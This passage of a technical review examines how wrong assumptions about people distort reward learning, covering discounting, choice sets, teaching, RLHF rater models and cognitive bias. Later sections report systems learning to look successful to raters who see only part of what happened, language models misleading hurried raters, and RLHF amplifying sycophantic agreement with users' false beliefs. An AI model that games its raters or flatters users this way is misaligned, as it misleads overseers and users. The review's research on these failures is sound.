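A naive person therefore buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated one never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. For noisy versions of all three, they prove that the reward function remains too ambiguous to determine the best policy under a different kind of discounting, even with unlimited observations of behaviour and the correct model of the human. In almost any environment where episodes end, this happens whenever the two kinds of discounting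 treat the first step of delay differently.

The gym example can show what this means for the naive person. Here are two reward functions.

| Person | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Both people value buying at 1 before they buy and exercising at −1 afterwards, so a learner can never tell them apart. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first person and −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 to the second. An assistant that corrects for impatience should therefore persuade the first person to go to the gym, but not the second.

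This limits what a learner can achieve by modelling a person's systematic errors. In Evans and colleagues' doughnut example, the learner could separate temptation from preference partly because it had a simple list of things the person might value. Skalse and Abate have not yet analysed a learner that assumes the wrong kind of discounting, such as one that uses an ordinary discount factor to model a person who discounts hyperbolically.

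#### Learning from several environments

A hidden reward that cancels out in one environment usually shows up in another, so a learner can detect it by watching the same person in both. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which environments to watch. The learner first tries every available environment in turn, then picks those from which it should learn the most.

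If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert seeks both reward and some unpredictability, the learner's loss provably has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward function that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

In one test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations spread over ten small random environments, and the researchers then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.03 when the ten environments were very different from one another, and 0.18 when all 100 demonstrations came from just one of them. Copying the expert's actions from one environment gave a loss of 0.15, so the reward function inferred from a single environment transferred slightly worse than imitation.

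Another test used mazes with three possible goals. The learner often chose to watch the expert in mazes with no solution. If the expert cannot reach any goal and wanders at random, the ordinary squares must all be worth the same, which rules out hidden rewards along the way like those in the waypoint example.

The experts in these tests matched the learner's human model. Villin and colleagues also prove that if the expert is slightly wrong about the task, or more or less random than the learner assumes, the extra loss is at most proportional to the loss from the expert's own mistakes. This extra loss remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. For a wrong assumption about randomness, it grows with the square of the mismatch, so an error of 20% can cause four times as much extra loss as one of 10%. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies, but in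 Villin and colleagues' setting the scale of the rewards matters because the system weighs reward against unpredictability.

This is the most reassuring result so far about using a slightly wrong human model in new environments. It depends on the strong assumption that a single reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Short-sightedness seems to violate this assumption. In the waypoint example, no single value for the goal explains the person's behaviour at different distances. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 for someone whose discount factor is 0.94 infers that the goal is worth 1.94 if it is three steps away, 1.80 if it is ten and 1.18 if it is fifty.

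## Which wrong assumptions about the person do least harm

Even if every model of the human is wrong somewhere, a designer may be able to choose which way it is wrong. For example, overestimating the rationality parameter β does more harm than underestimating it. Researchers have looked for similar rules for assumptions about whether the person is trying to teach and which options the person had.

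### Mistaking a literal person for a teacher

A designer may not know whether people will try to teach a learner (pedagogic) or simply do the task (literal). Milli and Dragan compare two mistakes, treating a literal person as pedagogic and treating a pedagogic person as literal, and prove that their ranking is the same for every task.

Let U(person, learner) be the payoff that a person and a learner share, which can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the learner's inference. The proof takes three lines:

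1. U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic learner is the best possible response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person does.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal learner is the best possible response to a literal person.

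A literal learner with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal person.

The proof assumes that the payoff is shared and that each learner responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects. The person can be irrational in any way, as long as their attempt to teach a literal learner doesn't make the result worse.

The ranking does not show how large the gaps are, and any of them could be zero. It also compares learners working with different people, whereas a designer can choose only the learner. As one would expect, the better learner is the one whose model matches the person, which is the literal learner for a literal person and the pragmatic learner for a pedagogic one. The ranking adds that the literal learner's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic learner's, since both do worst with a literal person and the pragmatic learner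 does no better there.

A designer who cares about the average result also needs to know the probability p that a person is pedagogic. The pragmatic learner is the better choice if

p × (its advantage with a pedagogic person) > (1 − p) × (its disadvantage with a literal person)

In the earlier example of the pavement and the grass, with α = 1 and one level of reasoning, the average log loss with a pedagogic person is 0.313 for the pragmatic learner and 0.340 for the literal one. With a literal person, it is 0.514 for the pragmatic learner and 0.477 for the literal one. The pragmatic learner does better on average if more than about 57% of people are pedagogic. In Milli and Dragan's version, pedagogic people always use permitted grass, so a pragmatic learner assigns zero probability to the truth whenever a literal person uses the pavement next to permitted grass. Its log loss is then infinite,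 so it is the better choice only if everybody is pedagogic.

### A test on people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which 60 participants did a task and some also taught it to an observer. Each learner guessed whichever of eight possible reward functions it rated most probable. The models of literal and pedagogic people came from later work by Ho and colleagues, with settings chosen to match the same demonstrations.

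As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal learner did with the teaching group. But the literal learner guessed correctly more often than the pragmatic learner even with the teaching group, though not significantly. The pragmatic learner should have done better there, and it did in simulations where teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from the model.

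One possible difference is that some people in the teaching group didn't really teach. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

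Another model lets a person switch between literal and pedagogic behaviour from one action to the next. An even mixture of the two best fitted the teaching group as a whole. If every simulated person used that mixture, the pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 90% when the mixture varied between people as much as it did in the data. Differences between people therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than a moderate amount of literal behaviour from everyone does.

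This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic learner with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner is more robust to these departures.

The experiment covered only one task and one model of teaching, so it does not establish that a literal learner is better with real teachers. But the conditions favoured the pragmatic learner, because participants earned more by teaching well and Ho and colleagues had tuned the teaching model to the participants' behaviour. A pragmatic learner that gains nothing under these conditions seems unlikely to do well with people who have no such incentive to teach well.

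### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner by giving it the mixed model, but its guesses were no more accurate. The mixed model had predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model did. They show with a small counterexample that a human model can get better at predicting behaviour while getting worse at inferring rewards.

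The example uses abstract symbols, but it could describe people making drinks. Suppose there are nine records, each with a note of what the person wanted.

| Person wanted | Took the teapot | Boiled the kettle | Took the coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In two models of the human, A and B, people who want tea take the teapot with probability 2/3 and boil the kettle with probability 1/3. In model A, people who want coffee boil the kettle with probability 1/3 and take the jar with probability 2/3, which matches the records exactly. In model B, the two probabilities for coffee are swapped.

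The predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a model gives to the recorded actions:

- Model A: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 64/19,683
- Model B: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 16/19,683

Model A predicts the actions better by a factor of four.

A model's inferential likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a learner using it gives to what each person really wanted. The learner initially considers tea and coffee equally likely. The teapot and the jar each identify the drink with certainty, so only the three kettle records affect the product. Under model A, boiling the kettle is equally likely for both drinks, so each of these records contributes a factor of 1/2. Under model B, someone who boils the kettle wants coffee with probability 2/3 and tea with probability 1/3.

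- Model A: (1/2)³ = 1/8, or about 0.125
- Model B: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148

Model B is better than model A at inferring what people want, although it is worse at predicting what they do. Milli and Dragan's paper has (2/3)³ in the last line, which would make model A better on both measures. The correct term is (2/3)², because only two of the people who boiled the kettle wanted coffee.

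Bayes' rule shows how the two measures can come apart:

P(action | reward) = P(reward | action) × P(action) / P(reward)

The prior, P(reward), is the same for both models, so a model can predict better just by being more accurate about P(action), which is how common each action is overall. In the example, model A is 4.74 times as good as model B on P(action) and 0.84 times as good at inference, which makes it about four times as good at prediction.

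The example depends on a wrong prior. Six of the nine people wanted coffee, but the learner assumed an even split, and model B's error partly offset this. With a prior of 2/3 for coffee, the inferential likelihoods are 0.148 for model A and 0.128 for model B, so model A is better at both prediction and inference. On average, no model can infer better than a completely correct one combined with a correct prior. But when every available model is wrong, the one that predicts best may not infer best, even if the prior is correct. Shah and colleagues' simulations of learned planners contain an extreme case of this.

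*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a milder version of this in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Of eight human models, one that only imitated recorded players predicted their actions best, with an average log loss of 1.89 when they built alone. But its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had completed 41% of a house on average, compared with 80% for real players. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions slightly less well, with a log loss of 1.98, but completed 75%, and models of this type produced the best assistants overall. Two models that assumed players were close to optimal predicted much worse, with log losses of 6.85 and 12.23. The paper compared the assistants using simulated players, and measured how much the assistants helped rather than what they inferred.

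Milli and Dragan suggest choosing human models by their inferential likelihood instead. This likelihood is harder to calculate because Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network that avoids the sum, but both approaches need examples with known rewards.

### Being wrong about the person's options

A learner can also assume the wrong choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet and a smaller, more expensive one with flashy packaging, and the person notices only the flashy one and buys it. A learner that assumes the person compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

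If a person does something outside the assumed choice set, the learner can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe action. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases where the error stays hidden. They simulated people who chose the best path available in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The learner was given the value of the goal but had to infer the value the person placed on lava and on each extra step. For each type of error, they tried 24 combinations of grid and choice sets. They measured regret against a learner with the correct choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

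| Options the learner assumed | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the learner did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the largest of which was 24.7.

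Freedman and colleagues explain how these happen. In one case, a person could choose only between two bad paths, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's choice set left out the rejected path and included several others, all of which were shorter and had less lava than the one the person took. The chosen path was therefore the worst in the set, and the learner inferred that the person preferred long paths with more lava. This cannot happen if the learner's choice set includes everything the person could have done, because it then contains the even worse path they rejected. It also cannot happen if the person could have chosen the best path.

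Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors are harmless on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. If the person chooses from X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is the reward earned by assuming X minus the reward earned by assuming Y. If the person chooses from Y and the learner assumes X, the regret is the same number with the opposite sign. When both situations are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

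That condition is unlikely to hold in practice. When designers get the choice set wrong, they usually do so by assuming that people could have done anything the robot can do, not by swapping choice sets at random. In a further simulation, Freedman and colleagues modeled a person who considered only paths that end at the goal. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through some lava instead. The learner assumed the person had rejected the better path, and its regret was 0.67.

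Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. The average benefit of −0.04 does not support this, since chance could easily produce a difference of that size in 24 trials. The better argument is that a large choice set prevents the worst disasters.

#### The case for assuming fewer options

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the opposite. The authors imagine someone using a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that they can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee.

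Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the person wanting to keep the coffee and wanting to spill it. The value of a path is the share of the coffee kept if the person wants to keep it, and the share spilled if they want to spill it. With β = 5, the learner infers the following after the person spills 75%.

| Spills the learner thinks were possible | Probability that the person wants to keep the coffee |
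|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% |
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
| 75% only | 50% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a learner assumes a perfectly rational person had more options than they did, it can at worst become certain of the wrong reward function. For example, a learner that makes this mistake becomes fairly sure that the person wants to spill coffee. If the learner assumes the person had fewer options than they did, at worst it learns nothing and keeps its prior.

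The coffee example also weakens Freedman and colleagues' advice. The oversized choice set includes everything the person could have done, even spilling the whole cup, but the learner still infers the opposite of what the person wants.

The two papers also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes a learner overconfident, while in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the learner underconfident. Noisy rationality may explain some of this. If the person is perfectly rational, each extra option can only rule out more reward functions, but if the person is noisily rational, an extra option almost as good as their choice weakens the evidence, because they might easily have taken it instead. For the same reason, Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee does not extend to noisily rational people. A learner that leaves out an option may miss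 that the person would have taken it under a rival reward function.

A learner also can't find the choice set by waiting for more demonstrations, since people rarely demonstrate their worst options. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives by altering what the person did: they add small random errors, leave out some joystick movements or make the movements less varied. These clumsier versions usually spill more coffee, so the learner can infer that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

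In a study with ten students, this method estimated the true reward function better than one that assumed any movement was possible, and participants preferred the results. The researchers had designed all three tasks so that people couldn't demonstrate what they wanted. The study is therefore good evidence for assuming fewer options when people struggle with the controls or overlook alternatives, but weaker evidence for doing so with skilled people, because the learner would ignore information in the options they rejected.

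### How defenders of pragmatic learning can respond

Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot has an advantage even if its human model is inaccurate, because it responds more to what the person does. Their block-building game shows both the benefit and the risk. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the rest want the tall one, and the literal and pragmatic robots both know this, the literal robot always completes the tall shape and fails 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot never fails with pedagogic people, but it fails 40% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, which the robot takes as a request for the wide one.

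On these numbers, the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of people teach. If 70% did, as in Milli and Dragan's data from a different task, the pragmatic robot would fail 12% of the time. People who understand its failures can also avoid them by starting on top, but they can do nothing about the literal robot's failures.

#### Fitting the model to each person

A learner can also try to work out whether each person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, apply Bayes' rule to the reward function and the person's teaching strategy together:

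P(reward, strategy | action) ∝ P(action | reward, strategy) × P(reward, strategy)

In one simulation, a person shows a robot which screws count as short by pointing to one of them. Some people point to the longest short screw, which nearly reveals the cutoff length, and others pick a short screw at random. A robot that inferred the strategy along with the cutoff made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed everyone used the same strategy, whichever strategy it assumed. In another test, 90% of people pointed to the longest short screw, but the robot initially gave the two strategies equal probability. It still did better over time than a robot that always assumed people pointed to the longest one.

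A larger simulation used grids in which simulated people's demonstrations favoured nearby high rewards or nearby low ones to varying degrees. A learner that inferred the degree had smaller losses than one that assumed either extreme, even when some actions were completely random. But Losey and O'Malley did not compare it with a learner that assumed no bias, as a standard literal learner would. The simulated people also mostly behaved in ways that the learner's model allowed for.

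There is little evidence about whether this works with real people. Milli and Dragan state that estimating how pedagogic each person is makes no difference, but the results they present use the same mixture for everyone. Fitting the mixture to each person might still help, given how much participants varied, but it would not correct for the unidentified ways people depart from both models.

#### Helping people teach

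Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the learner simple and helping people teach it. Their ranking supports this, since a literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one.

Two experiments found that novices can improve quickly. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), 32 participants taught movements by choosing two points along the path they considered informative. Guidance based on a score for their choices improved both their demonstrations and the robot's performance. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) had 20 novices teach a robot arm by rating eight of its movements. Half of them practised with the ideal rating displayed next to their own. For this group, the robot's error fell by 89% after training on the skill they had practised. On a new skill, their ratings were 64% closer to the ideal, but the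 robot's 70% improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The group without guidance did not improve significantly on either skill.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the researchers already knew the ideal ratings, some of which were counterintuitive. For example, one movement that reached the target received the lowest possible rating because it was too large. The participants were therefore learning what to value as well as how to communicate it. That is fine for operating a robot arm, but a learner that is supposed to discover people's values cannot start by teaching them what to value.

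In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to train people to compare paths in the way the learner expects, without changing what they want from a path. After this training, people's answers came close to the learner's assumption. In a follow-up experiment, participants had to apply the training in a new setting, and their answers no longer fitted one of the assumptions they had learned to follow. The researchers suspect that the follow-up's longer procedure was too tiring.

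## How wrong assumptions about raters distort learning from comparisons

Comparisons matter most today in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the language model usually learns to imitate good example answers first, and a penalty later keeps it from moving too far from that starting point.

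The standard assumption about raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality with two options and β fixed at 1:

P(rater picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score 1 − score 2)))

Training minimises the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If answer 1 scores one point more than answer 2, the formula assigns a 73% probability to the rater picking answer 1. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater picks answer 1 and 1.31 if they pick answer 2. When many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them pick answer 1, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 90%.

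The scores therefore summarise how often raters pick one answer over another. Whether they also measure how good the answers are depends on the human model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

### Judging the result or the play

In robotics and games, raters usually compare short clips of behaviour. Researchers have mostly assumed that raters prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

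Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by its regret, which here means how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible play. If actions have certain results, then

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a state. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret is 0 for the steps towards the goal and 4 for the steps away, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the steps towards it.

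When chance plays a part, regret compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action. A rater who judges by regret doesn't give credit for buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret has an advantage for the learner too. Suppose raters compare every possible pair of clips an unlimited number of times. Clips that contain only best actions have a regret of 0, so they rank highest if raters judge by regret. The learner can then identify the best actions in each state, even without the discount factor.

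Summed reward gives no such guarantee. If raters never make random errors, their choices show the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize, and the alternative is a safe option worth 0. Raters always prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth taking, or 9, which doesn't. The learner would learn more if raters made occasional errors, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

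Tasks that can end at different times cause problems even when raters do make errors. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. In the example above, it changes the reward per step from −1 to 1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the goal forever. When each clip contains a single step, as in most language-model training, comparisons based on summed reward provide no information about the discount factor.

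To see which model describes people better, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Players earn 50 points for reaching the destination, lose 50 for hitting a sheep, and lose one or two for each move, depending on the road. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

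Regret predicted new preferences better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Giving every choice a 50% chance scores 0.69, so neither model predicts single choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving policies more often than summed reward did, and with 180 or more, both always led to them.

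The game had no element of chance, so the test doesn't show whether raters ignore luck. The test's design otherwise helped the summed-reward model. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences purely to improve that model's performance, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

### Mistaking regret for reward

Systems that assume raters judge by summed reward have nevertheless worked well in practice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to explain this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) by working out what such a system learns if raters judge by regret.

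The learner fits a number to each action so that the sums of these numbers explain the raters' choices. If raters judge by regret, the numbers that fit are the actions' advantages. An action's advantage is minus its regret, so it is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. The learner then treats these advantages as rewards.

With perfect estimates, this mistake does no harm. Advantages sum to at most 0, and the only way to reach 0 is to take a best action every time. The advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with Φ set to V\*, and such shaping doesn't change any decision. It even speeds up learning, because the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

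Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is, so estimated advantages can all be too high or too low by the same amount. This error can matter a great deal. In the example with the goal, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Adding 1.1 to both gives 1.1 and −0.9, which fits the comparisons equally well. But a step away and a step back now earn 0.2 in total, so a system that maximises its total reward will step away from the goal and back forever.

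Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids. They compared systems that treated the learned numbers as rewards with systems that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which system would do better from whether the best policy ends the task and whether the best round trip has a positive or negative total. Adding steps after the end of the task to the clips, with a reward of 0, moved the zero point closer to the right place but didn't remove the problem, whereas taking the highest-scoring action avoids it.

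Language-model training mostly avoids the problem by luck. It treats a whole answer as one action and maximises each answer's score separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is an odd way to treat a conversation, where an answer affects what the user asks next, but it makes sense if raters judge by regret, because the answer with the highest advantage is also the best one for the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question could then score well even though it doesn't yet help the user. Knox and colleagues offer this interpretation, which requires raters to think about the rest of the conversation, but they don't test whether raters do so.

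### Pooling raters who disagree

A reward model usually learns a single score per answer from many raters. Suppose 80% of them think answer A is 1 point better than answer B. The other 20% think A is 10 points worse, perhaps because its advice would be dangerous for someone with their illness. If everyone is noisily rational with β = 1, 73% of the larger group and almost nobody in the smaller one will pick A. A then wins 58% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.34 higher than B. But on average, the raters value A 1.2 points less than B.

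That average assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which is debatable. Still, comparisons don't show how intense a strong preference is, because a rater who cares intensely can only pick B every time.

In this example, the illness is a hidden context, something that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Siththaranjan and co-workers have shown that fitting one score to such data ranks the answers as a Borda count would. This voting method ranks options by how often they beat the others.

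The calculus behind this is short. Suppose raters compare all pairs of answers equally often. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to one answer's score to zero gives

average win rate predicted by the scores = average win rate observed

An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed win rates.

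Now suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, with no random errors.

| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that only 42% do. B may be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the designer never chose this voting rule, and the result depends on C, which is nobody's favourite. A would have won if raters had compared only A and B.

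Sometimes no set of scores comes close to matching the raters' choices. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. This happens when three equal groups of raters rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. To match these choices, the preferred answer in each pair would have to score ln 2 higher than the other. The three differences would then add up to 3 × ln 2, about 2.1, but for any set of scores they must add up to 0. The reward model fits the choices best by giving all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

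Dong and colleagues argue that richer reward models can make this worse, because a model that distinguishes more answers also exposes more circles. In their experiments, on data including jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, models of intermediate richness often had the lowest error. However, a richer model can fit anything a simpler one can, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted fit its error could not be higher. The richest models' worse results must therefore come from limits on the data or the fitting.

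Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and co-workers that comparisons of two answers cannot identify the types of rater, so a designer cannot use them to find the groups and learn a separate score for each. For example, if all raters are indifferent between A, B and C, every comparison splits 50–50, but the same happens if half of them rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Asking each rater to rank all three would separate the two cases, because indifferent raters put B first a third of the time and the divided raters never do.

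### Raters who see only part of what happened

In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded it for a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this case and more recent ones, including language models that misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

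If the learner wrongly assumes that raters see everything, it will score each behaviour according to what raters believe happened. Training then rewards the behaviour that looks best to them, so a system can learn to appear successful when that is easier than succeeding.

Lang and Forré propose to model the raters' beliefs. If a rater praises the hand and the learner knows that the rater thought it had grasped the ball, the learner can give the credit to grasping. Earlier work by Lang and co-workers (2024) treated a belief as a set of probabilities for everything that might have happened, and showed in small theoretical examples that modelling such beliefs can help. Lang and Forré think this is unrealistic as an account of people. They describe a belief as a list of features, each with a strength:

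rater's score = Σ believed strength of feature × value of feature, where the sum runs over all features

The learner knows what raters believe and works out the values. It can then score a behaviour by the features it really has.

This doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose raters judge a coding assistant from its written report, and care about both whether the program works and whether the report is tidy. They believe that a program works exactly when its report is tidy. If they score tidy reports at 10 and messy ones at 0, the learner can infer only that the values of a working program and a tidy report add up to 10. A working program could be worth 10 and a tidy report nothing, or the other way round. A broken program with a tidy report could therefore be worth anything.

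The ambiguity goes away if raters also see a messy report with a live demonstration that the program works. If they score this at 9, working is worth 9 and tidiness 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs about what they see are varied enough to span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. The beliefs don't have to be true, as long as the learner knows what they are.

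Nobody has a list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that a learner can use a different list if a linear formula translates its features into the raters' features in a way that fits the raters' beliefs. They suggest taking such features from inside a large AI model. All of this is theoretical, and they leave practical tests to future work.

The learner may also have a partial view, for example when a chatbot can't tell what a user intends. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive an upper bound on the resulting error in the reward. Part of the bound shrinks with more comparisons, but another part, which comes from the learner's inaccurate model of what it can't see, does not.

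### Giving each comparison its own β

Raters also make predictable mistakes. In the Linda problem, a classic psychology experiment, people read about an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model that learns from such choices will give higher scores to answers with the same mistake.

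*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tries to prevent this by giving a low β to suspicious comparisons. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

On the larger of two datasets, the researchers set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, so β drops almost like a switch, from about 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5. Comparisons with a β near 0 have hardly any effect on the reward model. Because D depends on the chosen answer, a rater who gets the Linda problem right keeps full weight. This mattered on the smaller dataset, where a version that scored only whether the question invited bias led to 9% correct answers, compared with 55% for one that scored the chosen answer.

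The larger dataset had about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each case into a choice between the least biased answer, which they counted as correct, and the most biased one. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer, trained reward models on these labels, and used the reward models to train a language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

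| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1. They only rescale the scores, so the biased labels still outweigh the correct one. With separate values of β, the correct answer scores higher if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label, which lets the judge overrule the majority of raters.

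The judge's accuracy therefore limits how well the method works. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was close to chance.

These are large effects, but the raters were simulated and every question had an answer key. The researchers used the key to choose k and θ, and to correct the judge on biases it tended to get backwards. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such key. The method can also at best ignore a biased choice, whereas a learner with an accurate model of the bias could still extract some information from it.

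### Learning to agree with the user

Language models often agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it, a habit known as sycophancy. It tends to get worse after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this can happen. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(c × score)

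Here c measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 point more than corrections, it will agree 40% of the time after training with c = 1, 65% with c = 2 and 83% with c = 3. Real scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, and at high values of c a few very high-scoring answers can determine the result. The average difference in scores therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when c is small.

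Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of sampled answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest.

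These results show that reward models often favour agreement, but they don't explain why. Raters may prefer answers that support the user, or may share the user's mistake themselves. The reward model may also have failed to learn which answers are true. If raters do prefer agreement, the Bradley–Terry model could describe their choices perfectly and the scores would still reward false answers that agree with the user.

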